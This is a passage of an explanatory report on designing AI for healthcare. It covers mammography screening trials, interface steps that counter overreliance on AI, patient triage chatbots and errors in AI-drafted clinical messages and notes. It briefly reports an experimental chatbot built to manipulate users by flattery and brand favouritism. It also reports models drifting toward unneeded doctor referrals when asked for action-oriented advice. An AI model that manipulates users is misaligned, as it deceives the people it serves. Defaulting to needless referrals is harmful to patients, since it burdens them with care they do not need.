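|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although the cancer news site ecancer reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did. The improvement in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031).

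AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, according to ecancer, so radiologists did about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200. But in the diagnosis trial, a physician still had to work through every case.

MASAI cannot show how much of the extra detection came from sorting the scans and how much from marking them. The marks could also have anchored the radiologists, and most scans no longer had a second reader to correct a mistake. But the trial compared the whole arrangement, including any harm from anchoring, with reading by two people, and the arrangement did at least as well. This result is more useful to a hospital than knowing how often radiologists agreed with the AI.

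A hospital can go further and let AI clear low-risk scans without any human reading them. In another screening trial, this reduced radiologists' workload by 64% and increased the number of cancers found, but it also raised the rate of callbacks for further tests by about 15%. MASAI's results therefore don't justify removing the last human reader.

Sorting works well in screening because most scans show no cancer and follow-up eventually reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. A hospital that wants to sort urgent referrals the same way would need similar follow-up for patients the AI ranks low, to find out which serious cases received too little attention.

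### Steps that make users think

Asking for the user's answer first is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, an interface step that makes users think before accepting an output. Doctors used similar steps long before chatbots, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which they stop to reconsider a diagnosis.

Designers can also delay the AI's answer, hoping that users will form their own view while they wait. They can hide it behind a button until users ask for it. Or they can replace the answer with a question, such as "Did the headache come on suddenly?" instead of "This is probably a migraine". *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Danry and others in which people made better judgments when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation.

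Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how they did at picking the ingredient.

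| | AI shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse on these questions than people without an AI to mislead them. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

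Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the forcing designs also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that, in those cases, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. The researchers did not report this comparison, and the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the trade-off between overreliance and underreliance in earlier experiments.

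Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them, though on average only mildly. Those who liked a design more, or trusted the AI more, did worse when the AI was wrong, and those who found the task harder did better. Participants rated their willingness to use the system frequently at 3.8 out of 5 when the AI's advice appeared at once and 3.6 with the forcing designs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). A designer who chose between the interfaces by user satisfaction alone could easily pick the one that leads users to accept more of the AI's errors.

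The benefit also depended on *need for cognition*, a person's appetite for effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with forcing designs, compared with 2% without. For people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance. Both groups got the ingredient alone right much more often with forcing designs, rising from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. So forcing designs helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but mainly helped people high in need for cognition find the best alternative.

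A possible reason is that users had to find that alternative themselves. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises current forcing designs because they still explain only the AI's recommendation, not the other options. A doctor made to pause over "migraine" may start to doubt it, but gets no help in considering a bleed. An explanation that compares the two would give the doctor something to consider during the pause.

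Another approach is to show only part of the explanation, so that users have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, they worked less well than showing the complete solution. If a full explanation lets users check the answer quickly, hiding part of it makes checking needlessly hard.

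### When thinking harder does not help

AI systems that write long documents often show a plan first, but users can approve a bad plan as easily as a bad answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two questions that might make users check the plan more carefully. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither and clicked "Proceed".

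People who considered assumptions overlooked significantly fewer errors than those who considered what might fail. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance the most. However, neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that asking either question is better than asking none.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the simple averages in two ways. It associates the assumptions question with lower accuracy than no question, and it shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in this analysis, in which case it would support their conclusion. Until they clear this up, designers should treat the assumptions question as a promising idea to test.

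Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to what worked. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance. A team that asked its users which version to keep would probably have chosen the one with both questions.

Forcing designs failed more plainly in an experiment on mental health emergencies by Vejandla and others (2026), which Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe. In the experiment, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence with recommendations from a biased AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This may be because bias is hard to see in a single case. If an AI recommends calling the police more often for Black men, each recommendation can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone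 compares many cases, so spending more time on one case doesn't reveal it.

Changing the form of the AI's advice worked better in an earlier experiment on similar decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. Biased advice swayed them when the AI recommended an action, but not when it only attached a descriptive flag to the case. The flag left the decision to them, which may have protected them better than a pause before a recommendation would have.

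A simple warning can also work as well as one that requires a written reply. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without warnings, participants followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the written reply did harm, but it gives designers no reason to require one.

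### Where friction is worth its cost

A forcing step is worth adding when the errors it prevents matter more than the good advice it makes people reject and the time it takes. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI is wrong in the cases where the step appears. Let $g$ be the rise in right decisions when the AI is wrong, and $l$ the fall in right decisions when the AI is right. If a wrong decision does $k$ times as much harm in the first situation as in the second, and $c$ is the cost of the user's time in the same units, the step is worthwhile when

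$$k\,q\,g>(1-q)\,l+c.$$

The meal experiment gives rough values of 0.19 for $g$ and 0.05 for $l$. If all mistakes are equally bad and the extra time doesn't matter, the step improves decisions only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI is wrong only one time in twenty, following its errors has to be at least five times as harmful as rejecting its good advice for the step to be worthwhile. These values come from laypeople judging photographs of food, so designers should measure values for their own setting.

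By this calculation, it is better to add the step only to doubtful answers. In the previous section's example, 150 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and 105 of those were among the 190 with a red light. With the same values for $g$ and $l$, a forcing step on every answer would produce about 29 more right decisions when the AI is wrong and 43 fewer when it is right, a net loss of 14. A step on only the red answers would add about 20 and lose 4, a net gain of 16. If the step were a 30-second wait, it would take about an hour and a half in total for the red answers, compared with more than eight hours for all of them.

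A pause, like a warning, helps only users who can act on it. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but a patient who doesn't know the signs of a brain bleed learns nothing by waiting 30 seconds. Patients may also be less willing than radiologists to accept friction. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM expects professionals in high-stakes work to accept it more readily than consumers, who typically abandon systems that demand mental effort.

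Even a well-placed step can lose its effect as users get used to it. They learn to type a placeholder when an interface asks for their answer first, to check their messages during a delay, or to click the reveal button as soon as a case opens. The experiments above lasted about an hour or less, so they don't show how much of the benefit remains after months of daily use. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing steps can sometimes make automation bias worse, and mentions physicians' "alert fatigue". People who approve an agent's actions also pay less attention as they see more prompts.

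Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe several findings from computer security that could slow this decline. People get used to repeated warnings less quickly when the warnings change in appearance. They also disregard fewer warnings when these arrive at a natural break instead of interrupting a task. In one experiment, temporarily blocking a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. A prescribing system could wait until the doctor finishes writing an order, then block it only if the dose is dangerous.

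If the system's records show that users' first answers are getting shorter, or that users answer a question about assumptions in two seconds, the step is probably taking up time without making them think. Designers should then show the step less often, or use it to ask for something that users can't supply without looking at the case, such as the finding that best supports their answer.

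## Designing health chatbots for patients

Patients are especially hard to design for because they must choose which symptoms to report, interpret the chatbot's answer and act on it, often without anyone else seeing the exchange. A clinician would otherwise do or share these tasks, and a mistake in any of them can keep the patient from benefiting from good advice.

### How many people ask, and what they do next

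About a third of American adults use chatbots for health advice. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had done so in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports 34% from a Pew Research Center survey in June. A later KFF poll (2026) put monthly use at 29%, up from 17% two years earlier. According to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day.

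Many of these questions are harmless, such as what a lab result means. The riskiest use is deciding whether to seek care, because a patient who wrongly decides to wait may never reach anyone who could correct the mistake. In the March KFF poll, 16% of adults had used AI to make this decision about their physical health, and Pew's figure is 15%. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment is worth taking time off for.

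Most people who asked AI about their physical health (58%) later saw a doctor or other provider, but young adults were less likely to. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked and 21% had asked without following up, which is more than half of those who asked. Some had nothing seriously wrong, but others had trouble getting care, and telling them to see a doctor is not much use. About one user in five gave the cost of care as a major reason for asking AI, and about as many had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

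In the KFF poll, 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with what they learned about their physical health, but few patients find out whether an answer was right. Designers therefore need evidence other than user satisfaction to judge whether the answers are accurate.

### Where good advice got lost

Some of that evidence comes from the trial that produced the two headache conversations. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios from a set of ten that three doctors had written. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups consulted a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the National Health Service's. The researchers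 also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73% | Not reported |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with chatbot users | Better | No clear difference |

The rate of naming relevant conditions fell by about 26 percentage points when the models had to rely on what participants told them, and by at least another 34 points between the chatbot's replies and the participants' answers. The models' knowledge was therefore not the main problem in naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users.

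The first loss came partly from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned the pain's location, severity or frequency, though all three could have suggested gallstones. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be.

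The headache conversations had the same problem. Both participants knew from the scenario that the pain had come on suddenly, but only one told the chatbot. A single question might have prompted the other to mention this decisive fact.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. Another gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. One gave a British participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

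The second loss came from participants having to choose among the conditions the chatbots suggested. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, which is little better than picking at random from the chatbot's list.

Better communication would have helped participants less in choosing the right level of care. If they had copied the answers the models gave when tested alone, their accuracy would have risen by about 13 percentage points, but they would still have been wrong more than four times in ten. Designers need to improve both the chatbot's advice about where to seek care and the way it conveys that advice.

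The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients. Real patients can feel their symptoms and have more reason to pay attention, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. That alone may not close the gap between how well models do on their own and how well people do when using them, because the older models already recognised the conditions when given all the facts. Several tests from 2026 use newer models, but with written cases or simulated patients, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed for real people.

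### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a standard set, covering the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores poorly predicted how well people would do when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users were right less than 20% of the time.

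Testing with simulated patients worked little better. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and invent nothing. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

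The amount by which simulations were too optimistic varied, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct their average scores. On scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, real people scored only two or three points higher in choosing care and no higher in naming conditions. Designers can still use simulations to find faults cheaply, but not to determine which of two chatbots will serve real patients better.

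### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The same month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its *triage*, or how it decides how urgently a patient needs care and where (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. In the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the case needed.

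That figure comes from 64 responses about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one kind of asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in people who lack insulin, in 5 of 32. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it recommended emergency care every time. "Half of all emergencies" is therefore a poor summary of a test that found a serious weakness with one kind of asthma attack and a smaller one with ketoacidosis.

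ChatGPT Health also made the opposite error, recommending a doctor's visit in 65% of cases where the patient could safely stay at home. The rate was 95% when the message contained only symptoms and no test results or other measurements.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The prompt was unusual in that it required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency room, even if it would normally ask a question first.

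In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered by giving the original cases to six leading models, but not ChatGPT Health, and varying the wording and the answer format. The table covers the four case descriptions behind the 52% figure.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
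|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |

The rate tripled or halved depending on the format. Models did worse in free text, so the multiple-choice format did not cause the failures here. The same researchers had found the reverse in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. Three of five models chose the emergency room in every run when they could write freely, but in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter. In the first version of their paper, the researchers attributed the failures to the format rather than the models' capability, but they have since withdrawn that general claim.

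Part of the difference came from scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had told the patient to see a doctor soon, typically that same day. The four-letter scale has no option between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", so two AI judges scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Many of the answers also told the patient to go to the emergency room under certain conditions, such as a high glucose reading. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated most of them safe, and disagreed that the emergency room was the only appropriate place for the asthma patient who reported only symptoms.

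That defence doesn't cover the version of the asthma case that included measurements. The patient had low oxygen, poor airflow and raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues treat as signs of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health still chose the 24–48 hour option in 13 of 16 responses. Given the original prompt, the six other models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs. Because the format was the same, it can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's answers. The product may have been running on a weaker model, since the study's log lists a small one, GPT-5 mini.

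*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looked for the format effect inside three small open models. It found that the internal signals for medical content responded to the case in both formats but were inactive when the model picked a letter. Multiple choice lowered accuracy in the smallest model and seemed to raise it in the other two. Designers should therefore test a model in the format their product uses, whether that is a paragraph, a button or a colour.

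Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, could describe a dangerous asthma attack and still recommend waiting a day or more. Critics of the study showed that its 52% figure is not a stable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Neither side tested what patients would do with the advice. A conditional answer can satisfy a physician but fail a patient who has no glucose meter or who stops reading before reaching the condition.

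### Asking before advising

Doctors ask questions to get facts that patients may not volunteer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Chatbots often don't ask for the information they need. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) adapted real medical exchanges into 500 cases in which the patient reveals information gradually, and tested 11 models on some of them. When the model should have asked for more information, only 19% of replies did so. That rose to 33.5% when the researchers told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit to a doctor too early.

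Some of those four fifths of replies may still have contained a question. An AI judge gave each reply a single label, so a reply that gave advice and then asked something could count as advice. The researchers also capped the length of replies, which may have cut off some questions at the end. Much of the problem seems to be that chatbots give advice before hearing the patient's answers. When Hua and Ayubcha's team tried four cases on three models, 8 of the 12 first replies asked at least three useful questions, but 9 of the 12 gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything.

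A short instruction corrected the order. It told the models to ask the few questions whose answers would most likely change how urgent the case seemed, to correct unsafe plans, to recommend a level of care and to write a summary for a clinician. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice.

The instruction did not reliably produce the right questions. In one case, another AI played a patient with diabetes who had skipped an insulin dose but wrote only about vomiting and possible food poisoning. It answered only what the model asked. Before the script revealed the skipped dose, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. In a case of calf pain, the model uncovered the long car ride that made a blood clot more likely in all six runs. There were very few runs and the patient was simulated, but the failure is specific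 enough to act on.

Designers can write the essential questions for each common complaint themselves instead of relying on the model to generate them. For vomiting, one would be whether the patient has diabetes or takes insulin. The wording should match how people talk, since the patient in this case described a "sugar problem" and a skipped "shot". A question belongs on the list if any answer to it would change what the patient should do next. Other questions can wait, because each extra one makes a sick person more likely to give up.

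A chatbot that asks questions before giving advice can still include one line in its first message about when to get help immediately, since the patient may never answer. It should not suggest a diet for food poisoning until the patient has said whether they take insulin.

### Putting one action first

A reply can contain all the right advice and still leave the patient unsure what to do. Hua, Na and Ayubcha give the example of a person who told ChatGPT only that they felt dizzy. The reply began with advice to sit down, sip water and eat something, followed by a long list of symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, a list of common causes, and finally four questions. The questions were the most useful part, but a dizzy reader might never have reached them.

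A clearer reply would open with a single next step and put everything else below it or leave it out. The Oxford participants' trouble choosing between about two suggested conditions also supports this design. But neither study compared replies with one action to replies with several, so the benefit is an inference that designers should test.

The next step a chatbot recommends has to come from a list that fits the local health system. The Oxford researchers used five levels that match British services, including urgent primary care between a routine appointment and the emergency department. The American four-letter scale had no such level, so the advice "be seen today" did not fit anywhere on it. For patients who can't afford a doctor or get an appointment, the list could include a free nurse line or a walk-in clinic.

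In CARE-BENCH, most models scored better overall when asked for brief, action-oriented replies, but they also tended to send more people to a doctor. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 5.5% of the cases that needed professional care, down from 23.3%, but it recommended such care in 56.9% of the cases that didn't yet call for it, up from 43.1%. A chatbot asked to recommend an action may recommend seeing a doctor because that looks like the safest choice.

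When advice has to be conditional, the patient must be able to check the condition, and the reply must cover what to do if they can't. Several models in Fraile Navarro and Sheng's test did this well in the ketoacidosis case. Their advice was to check glucose and ketones, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or if the patient had no way to take them.

### Emergency rules that the model cannot overrule

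For a few dangerous combinations of symptoms, designers can use fixed rules instead of the language model to decide what care to advise. The model still interprets the patient's words, for example by recording "breathing kinda weird" as abnormal breathing. Ordinary software then applies the rule, such as advising emergency care for someone who has missed insulin, is vomiting and is breathing abnormally. The model may explain this advice but may not make it sound less urgent.

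Such rules can stop a chatbot from letting a reassuring sign override a dangerous one, as happened in some of ChatGPT Health's answers. It told one asthma patient that the condition "is unstable and needs prompt treatment" but still recommended care within 24–48 hours. Several of its explanations cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

Fixed rules also keep the opinions of friends and family from affecting the recommendation. In cases where two levels of care were acceptable, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 3% of responses when nobody had commented on the symptoms and in 13% when friends or family had played them down. Most of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

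Designers who see a safety message appear in one test can easily assume that it always will. Ramaswamy and colleagues also recorded when ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis banner in conversations about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added lab results and vital signs. Across the three scenarios with an identified method, which carried the highest risk, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%), compared with 25 of 128 (20%) in the other four scenarios.

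Fixed rules also raise false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people write about a headache and 10 of them need emergency care. A rule that catches 9 of those 10 but also flags 5% of the others would send 59 people to hospital, about 50 of them unnecessarily. That may be justified for a possible brain bleed, but a chatbot with a hundred such rules would send almost everyone to hospital, and patients would learn to ignore it. The rules should cover only the few conditions in which a delay of hours matters.

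Rules also can't apply to facts the patient never mentions, so the chatbot has to ask for the facts each rule depends on. Rules add little where the model is already reliable, as ChatGPT Health was with stroke. They are likely to help more in cases like the asthma attack, where the danger lies in a pattern and no single symptom sounds alarming.

### Confirming, then handing over

Before giving advice, a chatbot can restate in plain words the facts it is relying on and ask the patient to correct any mistakes. In Hua and Ayubcha's test, a 60-year-old man with pain in his upper abdomen wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep". The model took this to mean drinking water and called small sips a good idea. Asking "You're planning to drink alcohol and go to bed, is that right?" would have exposed the misunderstanding and made the man's plan explicit, so that the chatbot could advise against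 it.

A second confirmation can come after the advice, when the chatbot asks what the patient plans to do. Clinicians do something similar when they ask patients to explain a plan in their own words. This would address the larger gap in the Oxford trial, between what the chatbot suggested and what people concluded. The evidence for both confirmations is indirect, because it shows where misunderstandings arise but not that confirmation removes them. Confirmation also can't reveal a symptom that the patient hasn't thought of and the chatbot hasn't asked about.

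If the patient needs care, the chatbot should help them explain the problem to a clinician. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that Americans largely don't want medical AI to operate without human oversight, and that 47% expect it to worsen relations between patients and doctors, while 10% expect it to improve them. When a patient uses a chatbot alone, there is no human oversight unless the conversation leads the patient to talk to a person.

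A handover summary should state what happened and when, which danger signs the patient has and doesn't have, what the chatbot failed to find out, and why it recommended care. In Hua and Ayubcha's test, a short instruction that told the models to write a summary raised the number of conversations containing one from 0 of 12 to 10 of 12, but nobody rated whether the summaries were accurate or would help a clinician. The patient should read the summary before using it, since a tidy but mistaken one could mislead the clinician as well.

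The summary has to work outside the app. Many patients will read it aloud to a nurse on the phone or show it at a reception desk, so a few short sentences are better than a full transcript. A service that employs its own clinicians can send them the summary directly and tell the patient when to expect a reply. It should also tell the patient what to do if no reply comes.

### The headache conversation, redesigned

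The scenario described a 20-year-old man whose headache began at the cinema. The participant whom GPT-4o told to go to a dark room had reported the headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

In a redesigned version, the model would record a severe headache and a stiff neck, and a fixed rule would treat the two together as an emergency. The reply would open by telling him to go to an emergency department now and not to drive himself. It would explain in one sentence that these symptoms can mean bleeding or infection around the brain, which only an examination can rule out. It would not mention migraine or suggest rest, because either would give him a reason to stay at home.

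The chatbot would then ask whether someone could take him, and tell him to call an ambulance if not. It would wait until after that to ask whether the headache had come on suddenly, because the answer would help the hospital but wouldn't change the advice. His reply would complete a summary that he could show on arrival: a 20-year-old man with a sudden, severe headache since Friday evening, a stiff neck and pain in bright light, who has not yet said whether he has a fever or has hit his head.

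If he had written only that he had a terrible headache, no rule would apply yet, so the chatbot would first ask whether the pain had started suddenly, whether his neck was stiff, and whether he had a fever, weakness, confusion or a recent head injury. The same message would tell him to get emergency help if he felt drowsy or suddenly worse before he could answer. The chatbot would advise him about rest and painkillers only after he had replied.

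This design would send some people with migraine to hospital, because migraine can also make the neck sore. A team that found it was sending too many of them could add a question, such as whether the patient can touch their chin to their chest. It should first estimate how many people with a bleed would also say yes.

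## Helping reviewers find and correct errors in AI drafts

When patients write to their doctor, the reply may begin as an AI draft. More than 100 American health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Similar tools, called AI scribes, draft clinical notes from the audio of a visit. In both cases a clinician has to read the draft, correct it and take responsibility for the result.

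A physician who writes a reply from scratch has to read the patient's message and decide what the reply should address, but one who reviews an AI draft can skip that step. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. Someone who checked the draft sentence by sentence could easily have approved it, because the problem was a missing question.

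Correcting a draft also takes much more effort than accepting it, because the reviewer has to find the problem, look up the right answer and rewrite the text instead of clicking once.

### What physicians missed

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In the simulation, described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed drafts for 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors: one misspelled a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

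According to the medical reference site epocrates, 13 to 15 physicians failed to adequately address each of the four errors in the AI drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and only one physician corrected all four errors. Yet 75% said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted them.

These figures also imply that between four and eight physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that the reviewer checked the facts. A hospital that monitors only how many drafts go out unedited would count these physicians as careful.

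*For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, argues that omissions are harder to catch than false statements because a reviewer has to recognise what is absent. In Biro's simulation, however, five physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any one error. The simulation included too few physicians and errors to rule out a difference, but it shows that visible mistakes are hard to catch too.

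All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies. They may also have read more carefully than they would in a busy clinic, or less carefully because the patients were fictional. But the result fits the experiments in Lahore, where flawed AI recommendations lowered the scores of physicians trained to evaluate such recommendations.

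### Whether editing is quicker than writing

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a clinician would have to delete from and add to each draft to arrive at a reply that a real clinician had written. The researchers collected 146,000 portal conversations from a large rural health system, used most of them to train models, and built three test sets with 700 messages in all. They used a language model to match sentences between the drafts and the replies, so the results are estimates, not observations of clinicians at work.

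The best models reduced estimated edits by 25–26%. To see what this means, let $M$ be the amount of text that the draft and the clinician's reply share, $D$ the amount to delete and $A$ the amount to add. The estimated saving is

$$\frac{2M}{2M+D+A}.$$

The 25–26% saving is measured against the work of deleting the whole draft and writing the whole reply, not against starting from a blank page.

In drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large commercial models tested, about 20% of the text matched the clinician's reply, and the matching text covered about 43% of that reply. If the clinician would have written ten sentences, a 20-sentence draft would contain about four of them. The clinician would delete the other 16 and write the six that were missing, making 22 changes. A useless draft of the same length would require 30 changes, but a clinician starting from a blank page would write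 only ten sentences. The draft therefore saves effort only if reading and deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one.

The method probably overstates how much clinicians would edit, because it counts every sentence they would not have written themselves as a deletion, while a real reviewer might leave an acceptable sentence alone. When Seegmiller's team treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, estimated edits fell by only 24%, so much of the mismatch comes from differences between clinicians.

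The AI drafts rarely included questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% of drafts from models without special instructions. Those drafts included an assessment of the patient's condition in 89% of cases, compared with 34% for clinicians. When the prompt described the elements of a good reply, 26% of drafts included questions about symptoms, but assessments were as common as before.

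*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every message, even though 80% received no response, so a simple improvement would be to draft replies only to messages that need one. Using a draft shortened response times by about 7%, or 20 seconds, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* notes that time spent reviewing and editing might cancel the gain.

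Newer models may write better drafts than the ones in New York, but designers should still compare the full time clinicians take from opening a message to sending the reply, with and without a draft. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts won't bring a substantial benefit until clinicians need to edit less than 30% of each one.

### Errors in visit notes

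Visit notes have similar problems. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians in California rated 356 uncorrected AI-drafted notes of their own visits in July and August 2024.

| Problem in the draft | Share of notes | Share with a serious or imminent risk if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
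| Included something nobody had discussed | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Misreported or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Wording or omissions that could lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Altogether, 5.3% of notes contained an error that posed a serious risk. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The true rate of omissions may be higher, because the physicians typically rated the notes about four hours after the visit and could not report details they had forgotten.

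Among 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged. Leaving a note unchanged is not necessarily careless, since 68% of the rated notes had no reported problems. The average share of words that physicians changed ranged from 2% to 69%, so a hospital can't easily treat any one level of editing as a sign of careful review.

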